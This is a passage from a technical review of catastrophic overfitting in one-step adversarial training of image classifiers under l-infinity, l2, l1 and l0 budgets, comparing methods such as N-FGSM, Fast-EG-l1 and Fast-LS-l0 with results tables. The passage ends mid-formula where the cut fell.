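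The adaptive method did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255, but PGD evaluation overstates its lead over N-FGSM. At 16/255, its accuracy was 37.2% under 50-step PGD, 12 points higher than N-FGSM's, and 25.9% under AutoAttack, about 3 points higher.

A later comparison by Mehouachi and Jabari better isolates the shape of the step, because only the step differed between the networks. All were trained with a noisy start and a penalty on differences between predictions before and after the step. The FGSM version collapsed in one of three CIFAR-10 runs, and the adaptive version in none. But without the noisy start and penalty, the adaptive version collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with β at 4%.

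### What is known about l2

Mehouachi and Jabari began by observing that l2 training stays stable where l∞ training collapses. Their l2 run used ε = 32/255, about 0.125, a quarter of the usual l2 budget. Its perturbations were 14 times shorter than those of the l∞ run they compared it with, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the norm itself.

The one-step l2 network of Zhong and colleagues remained robust at the usual budget of 0.5. This is better evidence, but 0.5 is less than a third of the l2 length of 1.74 that an FGSM perturbation has at 8/255. The theory gives no reason to expect l2 training to be immune, since a large enough budget pushes $K$ past 1 and an l2 step can overshoot a peak just as an l∞ step can. For this reason, *SORA* derives a rule for shortening l2 steps. A fair test would raise the l2 budget to about 1.74 and compare l2 and l∞ training at equal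 perturbation lengths.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

*SORA* uses the parabola to decide how far the attack should move. Let $g'$ be the gradient at the end of a step of size α, and let $r = p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$ be the slope along the step at its end, divided by the slope at its start. The best step is then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

If $r = 0$, the attack stopped at the peak. If $r = -1$, it went twice as far as the peak and did not increase the loss. If $r$ is 1 or more, the loss is not curving downward and the largest allowed step is best. Computing the gradient $g'$ takes almost no extra compute, because the backward pass that updates the weights only has to continue through one more layer to reach the image.

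The method replaces α in the formula with a constant of 0.02, about 5/255, and uses a running average of $r$ from earlier batches. It caps the result at 2ε and then draws each value's step at random between zero and α*. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies unless the average $r$ is below about 0.68.

On CIFAR-10 that hardly ever happened, and the step stayed at its cap after a few early batches. The curvature estimate almost never changed the attack, so the method's robustness there must come mainly from its random start and random step sizes.

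On PathMNIST the estimate did matter. The step length changed throughout training, and the network kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the curvature rule lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step sizes lowered it only to 45.4%, so variety in the step sizes added almost nothing in this test, although *SORA* emphasises it.

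*SORA* uses the same settings on every dataset, but it chose two of them on PathMNIST. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 on that dataset cut accuracy under PGD to 19.9%.

The cosine between $g$ and $g'$, which *SORA* calls PertAlign, also gives early warning that accuracy under FGSM and PGD will separate. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the gap became visible. For small steps, PertAlign falls below 1 in proportion to the square of the step size, and only the part of the curvature that changes the gradient's direction contributes.

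### Perturbations as label signals

An attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network learns to classify attacked images partly from this signal. They compare this to a backdoor, where someone plants a pattern in training images so that the network associates it with a class. A closer parallel is "unlearnable" data, in which every image is correctly labeled but carries a perturbation that predicts the label. A network trained on such data learns the perturbations and does poorly on clean images.

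To test the idea, they kept a running average of the FGSM signs for each class and added a training term that favors perturbations that differ from their class average. For a ResNet-18 trained with random starts on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 14.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.8% to 73.3%. It also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

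The rescue fits the theory but does not prove it, because shorter steps and GradAlign also prevent collapse without using class patterns. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations of different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped after the collapse. This is harder to interpret, because a strong label signal should have kept them apart. They attribute the overlap to a separate pathway in the network that dominates the gradient, and describe the shared class patterns as weak. A more direct test would be to add one class's average perturbation to images of other classes and count how often a collapsed network predicts the first class.

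The comparison with backdoors also led them to examine the weights, and they found that collapsed networks had some weights far larger than the average in their layer. A penalty that grows steeply once a weight exceeds the average by about ten times that average kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 15.7% under AutoAttack. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights helped only partly. These large weights resemble the overgrown filter in the four-filter network and the growth that Lin and colleagues measured in early layers.

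### A drift that the training loss barely registers

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks a network's weights through a collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the current weights and a moving average of recent weights every 100 batches.

Over the 100 batches of the collapse, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0. The model with averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout.

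Pan then ran the attacks again at points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For pairs saved after the collapse, robust accuracy dropped along the line by 69% to 77% of its starting level, mostly in the second half, while the FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. Pan concludes that almost nothing in training pulls the weights back once they start moving in this direction.

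This percentage may make the loss look flatter than it is. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, its minimum is about 1.44, and predicting equal probabilities for all classes gives 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.8 would then be about a sixth of the range between these two values.

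In finer measurements, the direction cosine fell for 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy began to fall. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the typical image, and these tended to be the ones the network had classified by the smallest margin before the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so even a multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse if it uses few steps.

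Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with the averaged ones when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. It did not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too. Pan therefore applies it to a method that also penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the remedy and in none of four with it.

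Three of the four protected runs never triggered a reset, so they did not test resetting. In the fourth, three resets brought the network back to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one pass later and ended at 7.9%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

### How the explanations fit together

Gradient alignment, the participation ratio and the curvature rule all concern the input landscape, while Pan's interpolation concerns the weights. Changes in both can be part of the same event, since the weights determine the shape of the input landscape. In Pan's run, the FGSM and PGD directions became perpendicular over the same 100 batches in which the current weights lost their robustness.

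The label-signal account, which concerns what the network uses to classify attacked images, conflicts with the drift account on one point. If the label signal in perturbations makes attacked images easier to classify, training should favour the collapsed state. Pan finds that the loss is no lower in that state, and models the movement as noise without a preferred direction. However, Pan says this model fails for plain FGSM training, where the drift is biased, and the label signal could cause this bias. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled at the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss. Continuing Pan's measurements for longer after a collapse, without label smoothing, would show whether the loss eventually falls.

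The explanations based on length, variety and gradient concentration compete more directly, because each can explain a result that the others can't. Length can explain why shorter steps work without any randomness, variety why N-FGSM works with longer perturbations, and gradient concentration why training collapses on CIFAR-100 at values of p where it doesn't on CIFAR-10. Changing any of the three could make an overshoot less likely, so different remedies may work for different reasons. None of these remedies addresses a wrong choice of pixels, and Zhong and colleagues find that they do not fully prevent collapse under l0.

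## One-step training under an l1 budget

An l1 budget lets the attacker make a few large changes, as under l0, or many small ones, as under l∞. Jiang, Liu and colleagues report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that training is more likely to collapse under l1 than under l2 or l∞. They attribute this to attacks that nearly always make a few large changes. The l1 budget is convex, so the collapse can't be caused by the disconnected choices that make an l0 budget hard to search.

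### Averages of sparse changes

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and it consists of all weighted averages of the set's members. Zhong and colleagues describe the l1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the l0 budget. This is true only if something limits the size of each change, because averages of unlimited sparse changes fill the whole space. If no value can change by more than 1, the hull of all changes to at most $k$ values is

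$$\{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le k,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le 1\}.$$

The corners of this set are the changes that move exactly $k$ values by 1 each.

In an image with only black and white pixels, the match still holds under the pixel limits. In a uniformly mid-grey image, no value can move by more than 0.5, so averages of $k$-value changes have an l1 norm of at most $k/2$, and an l1 budget of $k$ allows much larger changes. The usual testing budgets don't match either. Twenty pixels have 60 values, so covering the hull of all changes to them would take an l1 budget of 60, not the usual 12.

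If the loss is linear, the input change that raises it most under an l1 budget can be sparse. But if the loss levels off as an input value moves further, spreading the change across values can raise the loss more, as in the two-input example.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests this on six networks without adversarial training. They ran three l1 attacks on each network and limited how far any single value could move. The l1 budget stayed at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for the larger ImageNet images. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under a limit of 32/255 or less. They also computed each perturbation's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of values that account for most of the change. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, this number rose from 37 to 90 even when the total change was the same.

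l1 attacks can also miss the dense perturbations in their own budget. On a vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without the limit and on 78.8% with a limit of 32/255. Every perturbation that obeys the limit is also allowed without it, so the unrestricted search must have overlooked some. On another network, running the attack five times instead of once halved a similar gap from 4 points to 2.

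Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. On a network trained against l1 attacks, the attack kept 97% of its success under a limit of 32/255. On two networks trained against l∞ attacks, the same attack needed large changes to single values, probably because l∞ training had made them resistant to small ones.

### SLIDE and l1-APGD

The plain l1 gradient step puts the whole change into one value, so an attack that uses it needs many iterations to change many values. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced SLIDE to speed this up. It moves the $k$ values with the steepest slopes by equal amounts:

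$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\right), \qquad e_i = \begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SLIDE skips values already at the end of their range if the gradient would push them past it. It usually moves the top 1% of values, which is 31 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If the resulting perturbation exceeds the budget, the projection $\Pi$ subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero.

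Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found that this projection wastes part of the budget because it ignores the pixel limits, so the attack has to clip the result afterwards. Suppose the budget is 1 and a step would raise one value by 1.0 and another by 0.8, but the first can rise by only 0.2. The projection reduces the changes to 0.6 and 0.4, and clipping then leaves 0.2 and 0.4, which uses only 0.6 of the budget. The exact projection onto the l1 ball within the pixel limits gives 0.2 and 0.8, which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein prove that computing the exact projection takes essentially no longer than computing the ordinary l1 projection.

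They also calculate how many values the best linear step changes under the pixel limits. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value can move by 0.5 on average before it reaches its limit, so a budget of 12 is enough to move about 24 values to their limits. The exact average is 24.7.

The l1-APGD attack uses the exact projection and adjusts both its step size and how many values it moves at once. It starts by moving 20% of all values. At regular intervals, it resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far, which usually brings it down to about 24 by the end. A stronger version runs the first 60% of its iterations with a budget three times and then twice the real one, and the rest with the real budget.

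On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks, with an l1 budget of 12 and 100 iterations each, SLIDE reduced robust accuracy to 32.3% and l1-APGD reduced it to 27.1%. Croce and Hein combined l1-APGD with another gradient attack and a random search to make an l1 version of AutoAttack. The l1 figures below come from this version unless stated otherwise.

### Collapse despite many steps

Under l1, training can collapse even with a multi-step attack. Croce and Hein saw this in their own experiments, and they cite an earlier network by Maini and colleagues, trained with multi-step l1 PGD, that had robust accuracy below 8% at a budget of 12. They had no definite explanation, but suspected that standard l1 attacks always produce perturbations of about the same sparsity, so the network never trains on other perturbations within the budget.

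Training with l1-APGD supports this. A ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of the attack, which started by changing 5% of the values instead of 20%, reached 60.3% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network tested. But l1-APGD also differs from the older attacks in its projection and step sizes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of varied sparsity. The network may have overfitted slightly to l1-APGD, since five attacks outside the test suite together lowered its robust accuracy to 59.7%.

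Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about one-step training. They call SLIDE's kind of update coordinate descent and find that it is strongly biased towards sparse perturbations. A network can learn to resist these and stay vulnerable to denser ones. Zhong and colleagues cite this work as showing that l1-AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses, so a test with SLIDE alone could miss the same perturbations as the training attack.

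The method of Shirian and colleagues could test the diagnosis directly. If a collapsed l1 network resists only sparse perturbations, an attack with a tight limit on each value should succeed about as often as a good unrestricted attack, and an attack that changes only a few values should mostly fail. A healthy network should show a smaller difference between the two restricted attacks.

### The Euclidean step

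Fast-EG-l1, the one-step method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces the coordinate step with the l2 gradient step but keeps the projection onto the l1 budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

For a testing budget of 12, α is about 3.5 and the training budget is 24. A step of this length usually far exceeds the l1 budget, so the projection removes the smaller changes and shrinks the rest. The gradient determines how many changes remain.

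The difference in density is large. If the gradient has normally distributed entries, both attacks start from the original image, and the pixel limits are ignored, the coordinate step divides the whole training budget of 24 equally among 31 values.

| | Coordinate step | Euclidean step |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 31 | about 770 |
| Euclidean length | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Predicted gain in loss, relative to the coordinate step | 100% | 70% |

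The Euclidean step's predicted gain is 30% smaller, but its squared length, which controls the bound on the curvature error, is only 7% as large. The Euclidean step would still change about 350 values for the more concentrated log-normal gradient from the previous section.

Density and length are hard to separate under l1. A total change of ε spread evenly over $m$ values has a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$, so spreading the same total over more values makes the perturbation shorter. Fast-EG-l1 could therefore work because it trains the network on denser perturbations, as Jiang and colleagues argue, or because a shorter step makes the linear approximation more accurate. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the coordinate step a smaller total, so that both steps have the same Euclidean length.

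### Robustness, time and memory

Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with multi-step training and with l1 versions of several one-step methods. They tested with l1 budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10, 6 for CIFAR-100 and 72 for ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and, for CIFAR-10, training time.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Hours | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
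|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (multi-step) | 55.8% | 2.58 | 42.2% | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 0.67 | 38.0% | 46.7% |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| ATTA | 46.6% | 0.67 | 33.7% | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| GradAlign | 36.4% | 1.52 | 33.2% | – |
| FGSM with random starts | 36.3% | 0.76 | 33.2% | 36.6% |

Fast-EG-l1 trained 3.9 times as fast as the multi-step method, with a training gap of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. Its lead over NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, was at most 2 points, but NuAT took about 50% longer on both datasets. GradAlign doubled the training time of FGSM with random starts and gave almost no improvement in robustness. This is consistent with the main problem under l1 being the choice of perturbations in the attack.

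Fast-EG-l1 also needs no additional memory. ATTA, by contrast, starts each attack from the perturbation it stored for that image on an earlier pass, so it must keep about 150 million numbers for CIFAR-10, and the total grows with the size of the dataset. A multi-step attack can discard each gradient after using it, so Fast-EG-l1's advantage over multi-step training is mainly that it takes less time.

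The training gap depends on whose results one uses. Zhong and colleagues measured 45.4% for Fast-EG-l1 on CIFAR-10 at the same testing budget, about 5 points below Jiang and colleagues' figure, and 49.2% with a smoother loss. Croce and Hein's multi-step network scored 60.3%, about 5 points above the multi-step result in the table. The gap between the lowest one-step figure and the highest multi-step one is 15 points, although differences in training set-up probably account for much of that.

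### Is the new step enough?

Jiang and colleagues report that Fast-EG-l1 trains without collapse, but their recommended settings change the training budget as well as the step. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 38.2% when they trained and tested Fast-EG-l1 at the same budget of 12, about 2 points above FGSM with random starts. It rose to 48.9% with a training budget of 18 and 50.3% with 24, then fell to 48.1% with 36.

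Clean accuracy also rose, from 69.7% to 78.4%, when the training budget went from 12 to 18. A stronger training attack normally lowers clean accuracy, so something probably went wrong at the smaller budget, though not necessarily a full collapse. The perturbations at a budget of 12 should still have been quite dense, since the Euclidean step would change about 430 values by the same estimate as before. Avoiding very sparse perturbations therefore doesn't seem to be enough for good robustness.

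Still, both changes are to the attack. Jiang and colleagues kept the l1 constraint and added no smoothing term to the loss, so stable one-step training under l1 doesn't require a different constraint or a smoothing term. In the comparison of roughness under the four norms, the l1 network was trained with Fast-EG-l1 and did not collapse. An l1 network that collapsed during training with a coordinate step would be a useful control.

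The l1 results show that collapse can occur under a convex budget, but non-convexity could still be harmful because the Euclidean step depends on spreading its changes. With hundreds of small changes, a one-step attack can choose many of the wrong positions and still hit some that matter. An l0 budget doesn't allow this. If an attack takes a Euclidean step from the original image and projects it onto an l0 budget of $k$ values, only the $k$ largest changes remain, at the same positions that a coordinate step would have chosen.

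## One-step training under an l0 budget

Ordinary adversarial training with one-step sPGD gives a CIFAR-10 network no measurable robustness to an attacker who can change 20 pixels. Zhong and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks with one and with twenty attack steps and tested them with sAA:

| Training method | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

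The training gap is 36 points for sAT and 31 for sTRADES, compared with the 5.5 points Jiang and colleagues found under l1. One-step sAT also failed on other architectures, scoring 0.8% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 0.1% with Swin, an attention-based network. One-step sTRADES reached 71.0% and 43.2% on the same networks, so a ConvNeXt trained with one step was more robust than a PreActResNet-18 trained with twenty.

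### How the collapse looks

Zhong and colleagues found that under an l0 budget, clean accuracy swung widely throughout training, unlike the sudden switch that marks a collapse under l∞. The swings continued even near the end, when the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. They take the swings as a sign of a rough weight landscape, because small changes in the weights abruptly changed the network's performance. Training collapsed at all three budgets they tried (20, 40 and 120 pixels), although the attack started from random perturbations, which helps under other norms.

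The collapsed networks also classify attacked images better than clean ones. The network trained with a 20-pixel budget got 77.5% of clean test images right and 90.4% after the one-step attack. Since the attack is supposed to raise the loss, the network must have learned to use the perturbations.

The label-signal account of Zhao and colleagues could explain this. sAT trains only on attacked images, so a network can come to depend on traces of the correct label in the perturbations and do worse on images without them. The lack of clean training images can't be the whole explanation, because 20-step sAT doesn't use them either, and its network still classifies 84.5% of clean images correctly.

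Giving the one-step attack a wrong label could test whether the perturbations carry a label signal. If they do, the collapsed network should often predict that label. Changing 20 random pixels instead would be a useful control. If that also raised accuracy, the network might simply have adapted to damaged images.

### How one step chooses its pixels

With only one step, sPGD's choice of pixels depends heavily on their random starting scores. Zhong and Liu set the step size for the scores to a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, one step moves the 1,024 scores by a Euclidean distance of 8, or 0.25 per score if they all move equally.

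If the starting scores have a standard normal distribution, the 20 highest start above about 2.1. The step can raise only about 15 pixels from zero to that level, even if the gradient is zero at all the others. With a more evenly spread gradient, most of the chosen pixels would have started with high scores.

The colours are random at first too, and the attack updates each pixel's score using the colour change stored for that pixel. If the stored colour is wrong, the score may fall even for a pixel that could fool the network in the right colour. The step size for the magnitudes is 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, so after one step the colours still depend a lot on the random start. With twenty steps, the attack can cross the whole range several times and correct its early choices of pixels.

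A one-step attack could be less random if the top-$k$ rule chose pixels using the gradient at the clean image. Zhong and colleagues do not report training with such an attack, so their results show that one-step sPGD fails, but not whether a better one-step l0 attack would also fail.

### Wrong size or wrong place

After an l∞ collapse, a network often misclassifies images perturbed with a shortened FGSM step. Zhong and colleagues tested for the same effect under l0 by multiplying one-step perturbations by a factor between 0 and 1. Every perturbation changed 20 pixels, even for networks trained with larger budgets. The table gives the accuracy of the three collapsed networks.

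| Perturbation size | Trained with 20 pixels | Trained with 40 pixels | Trained with 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 77.5% | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% | 64.3% | 24.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% | 79.8% | 41.5% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 90.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 1 (full perturbation) | 90.4% | 89.6% | 67.6% |
| sAA, 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They conclude that shrinking the perturbations does not produce successful adversarial examples. This is a little too strong, because accuracy at a size of 0.2 is 6 to 8 points lower than on clean images. At that size, the perturbations fool the network trained with 120 pixels on at least a quarter of the images it would otherwise get right. So some overshooting happens under l0 too, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, since sAA fools all three networks on every image.

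The test also changes the magnitudes in only one way, by scaling all 60 colour values of the twenty pixels in proportion. Other colours at the same pixels might fool the network far more often, especially since one step leaves the colours partly random. A better test would keep the chosen pixels and optimise only their colours over many steps. If this attack still failed, that would show that the problem was the choice of pixels.

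Zhong and colleagues also counted the pixels where the one-step and sAA perturbations differ and divided this number by the budget. The ratio is 2 if the attacks choose entirely different pixels, and about 1 if they choose the same pixels but give them different colours. The measured ratios lie between about 1.75 and 2, so the attacks share at most about a quarter of their pixels.

Random choices would give values in the same range. Two random sets of $k$ pixels out of 1,024 have an average normalised distance of

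$$2-\frac{k}{1024},$$

which is 1.98 for 20 pixels, 1.92 for 80 and 1.88 for 120. One-step sPGD may therefore choose pixels little better than chance does, as its dependence on random starting values would suggest.

But a low overlap with sAA doesn't prove that the one-step attack chose bad pixels, because many different sets of pixels may fool the same network and sAA stops once it finds one. Comparing two separate runs of sAA, which might also share few pixels, would show how much overlap to expect from good attacks. The networks in this comparison were trained with 20-step sAT, so the low overlap describes a one-step attack on partly robust networks and might not hold for the collapsed ones.

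### Training with more pixels

An attack that changes more pixels is more likely to include the ones that matter, so the standard l0 recipe trains with 120 pixels and tests with 20. Zhong and colleagues call this the multi-ε strategy. They report that the training attack covers more of the 20 pixels chosen by sAA when the training budget is larger. They describe this as a result for the one-step attack, but the plot's caption names 20-step sPGD, so it is unclear which attack they measured.

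Some of this improvement would occur even if the pixels were chosen at random. A random set of 20 pixels would include 2% of the pixels sAA chose on average, and a random set of 120 would include 12%. Testing whether a larger budget also helps the attack choose better pixels would require subtracting these figures.

One-step sAT had 0.0% robust accuracy at all three budgets, and its clean accuracy fell from 77.5% with 20 pixels to 32.5% with 120. The same increase in budget nearly doubled the robust accuracy of 20-step sTRADES.

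The budget matters much less in the one-step method that Zhong and colleagues recommend, which uses soft labels, clean examples and random noise. It reached 61.4% with 20 pixels, 62.1% with 40 and 63.0% with 120, and never collapsed. The gain of 1.6 points is only about twice the standard deviation between runs (0.7 points). However, the noise can change up to twice as many pixels as the attack does, so it may provide some of the benefit of a larger attack budget.

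### Remedies from other norms

Zhong and colleagues also tried one-step methods developed for l∞ and l2 budgets and tuned each method's settings for l0. In the table, N marks methods that add random noise to the training images.

| Method | Main change | Robust accuracy under sAA |
|---|---|---|
| ATTA | Starts from an earlier perturbation of the same image | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | Aligns gradients at nearby inputs | 0.0% |
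| FLC Pool | Removes high frequencies when the network reduces resolution | 0.0% |
| N-LAP | Perturbs the weights layer by layer during training | 0.0% |
| N-AAER | Penalises examples whose loss fell under attack | 0.1% |
| N-FGSM | Adds noise only | 0.3% |
| Free training | Reuses one backward pass for attack and weight update | 8.9% |
| Fast-BAT | Treats attack and training as a two-level optimisation | 14.1% |
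| NuAT | Penalises different outputs on clean and attacked images | 51.9% |
| 20-step sTRADES | For comparison | 61.7% |

They explain this by saying that most of these methods do nothing to improve the choice of pixels. GradAlign fits this explanation, because it makes the loss more linear between nearby inputs, while an l0 attack can move a pixel across its whole range. N-AAER's result is more surprising, because it barely helped even though it targets examples that the attack has made easier to classify, which are what the collapsed l0 networks produce.

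ATTA and free training both continue from earlier perturbations, so they could spread a longer search for pixels over several weight updates. To do so, they would need to store the pixel scores, because the finished perturbation contains only the last choice of pixels. Zhong and colleagues do not say how they adapted either method to sPGD, so the methods' low scores may partly reflect the adaptation.

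NuAT was the clear exception, only about 10 points behind 20-step sTRADES. Both the NuAT and sTRADES losses would penalize a network for using perturbations as label signals. NuAT's success therefore suggests that the training loss matters as well as the choice of pixels.

### Twenty steps can also fail

In 20-step sAT, stopping the attack on an image as soon as it succeeds also prevents collapse. When Zhong and colleagues removed this early stopping, training diverged with a budget of 120 pixels. They therefore compared training with and without early stopping at 40 pixels, where the network trained without it again lost its robustness to sAA.

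The result shows that extra attack steps are not enough. Without early stopping, the attack keeps raising the loss on images the network already misclassifies. The network then trains on more extreme examples, even though the attack has had more steps to find good pixels. Early stopping weakens the training attack but makes the trained network more robust. It can't help a one-step attack in the same way, because there are no later steps to skip.

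Zhong and colleagues also plot the length of the weight gradient, which becomes far larger without early stopping. The plot's scale runs to seven million, but they don't say whether this is the gradient of the average loss or a sum over many images. If it were the average, then at the starting learning rate of 0.05, and ignoring momentum, a gradient of one million would move the weights a distance of 50,000 in a single update. That would change a typical weight by about 15 and almost certainly wreck the network.

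A large gradient does not necessarily change abruptly, so the large gradients they take as evidence of roughness do not establish it on their own. Since $2L_\theta$ bounds the gradient for any single image, gradients this large mean that the network's outputs have become extremely sensitive to its weights. That sensitivity could have arisen before the collapse or because of it.

Training with 20 steps may also have failed in a different way. Accuracy under the training attack, 20-step sPGD, would show whether it did, but the plots show only gradient lengths and robust accuracy under sAA. If the network also failed against the training attack, training had simply become unstable.

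### Cause and effect

Zhong and colleagues argue that roughness makes the collapse worse, but when summarizing their measurements they claim only that the two are strongly correlated. There are at least three possible explanations for the correlation: roughness could cause the collapse, the collapse could cause the roughness, or a poor choice of pixels could cause both.

The best evidence that roughness is a cause comes from comparing one-step sAT with one-step sTRADES. Both use the same one-step attack on the ordinary classification loss, but switching to the sTRADES training loss raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 31.0%. However, the sTRADES loss does more than smooth the landscape. Its terms for clean accuracy and stability under attack could both prevent a network from relying on label signals, even if roughness played no part.

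Other results count against roughness as the main cause. N-LAP perturbs the weights during training, which should favour flatter regions of the weight landscape, yet its robust accuracy was 0.0%. There are no curvature measurements for N-LAP, so its landscape may have stayed rough. One version of one-step sTRADES stayed robust even though its loss surface was almost as high as that of the collapsed sAT network.

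Collapse may instead cause the roughness. Lin and colleagues saw the weight landscape sharpen as the network collapsed in l∞ training, which supports this explanation. If l0 networks behave the same way, collapse would explain much of the measured roughness, but not what starts the collapse or why early stopping prevents it.

Poor pixel choice could start it, because the network would learn to handle the pixels the attack chooses and remain vulnerable everywhere else. Any reliance on those pixels could then make the network more sensitive to changes in both the image and the weights. Zhong and Liu's results for PGD0, which tends to get stuck on its first choice of pixels, support the first part of this account. The table combines them with the sPGD results, again under sAA with 20 pixels.

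| Training attack | Ordinary loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0, many steps | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| sPGD, one step | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| sPGD, 20 steps | 36.2% | 61.7% |

The PGD0 network trained with the ordinary loss kept 56.0% accuracy against PGD0, so it had learned to resist its training attack without becoming robust. The TRADES loss hardly helped. Part of the difference from sPGD may come from the training budget, since the PGD0 networks used an earlier paper's settings. But sTRADES trained with only 20 pixels still reached 34.0%, so the budget alone probably doesn't explain PGD0's failure.

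Pixel choice also affects the results within sPGD. Zhong and Liu varied how many iterations the set of pixels could stay unchanged before the attack drew new random scores. With 20-step sTRADES, robust accuracy was 61.7% with a limit of ten iterations and 51.7% with a limit of three. The number of steps and the training loss were the same, so discarding the pixel scores too early probably lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. They also trained against random search with 20 iterations, which produced almost no robustness.

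A poor attack and an unsuitable training loss most plausibly both contribute to these failures. Poor pixel choice alone does not explain why one-step sTRADES avoids a complete collapse with the same attack under which one-step sAT collapses, or why 20-step sAT fails without early stopping even though its attack has more steps to find good pixels. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because the attack chooses pixels using linear forecasts, which are less reliable when the network responds more sharply to its inputs. How much of the loss's effect comes from roughness is still unknown.

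Mixing the two attacks could separate these causes. A 20-step attack would choose the pixels, and a one-step attack would then restart from random colours at those pixels. This would save no time, but it would show whether good pixels are enough to prevent collapse under the ordinary loss. The opposite experiment would train with the TRADES loss on randomly chosen pixels. If those networks became nearly as robust as those trained with one-step sTRADES, the change of loss would matter far more than the choice of pixels.

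## Smoothing the loss with soft labels and clean examples

Zhong and colleagues prevent the l0 collapse mainly by changing the training loss. Their method, Fast-LS-l0 ("fast loss smoothing"), still uses one-step sPGD but reaches 63.0% robust accuracy under sAA on CIFAR-10, against 0.0% for one-step sAT. They attribute the gain to a smoother weight landscape. Their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the new loss no longer rewards a network for classifying attacked images better than clean ones.

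### The recipe

The loss combines two older methods. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\tilde h), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\tilde h)=\sum_j h_j\log\frac{h_j}{\tilde h_j}.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities for the clean image, and $\tilde h$ is the same for the attacked image. The KL divergence penalty is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they differ more. The label appears only in the first term.

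Self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2020, replaces each label with a soft label that spreads probability over several classes. The soft label is a running average of the network's past predictions, starting from the true label.

Fast-LS-l0 handles each batch of images as follows.

1. Change randomly chosen pixels in each image, up to twice as many as the attack may change. This is an l0 version of the noise in N-FGSM.
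2. Attack the noisy image with one step of sPGD, which tries to raise the loss measured against the soft label $t$.
3. Compute the class probabilities $h$ for the noisy image. In the second half of training, also update the soft label, $t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\,h$.
4. Give the image a weight $w$ equal to the largest entry of its soft label.
5. Update the network on the combined loss.

For a batch of $m$ images, with noisy versions $x_i'$, the combined loss is

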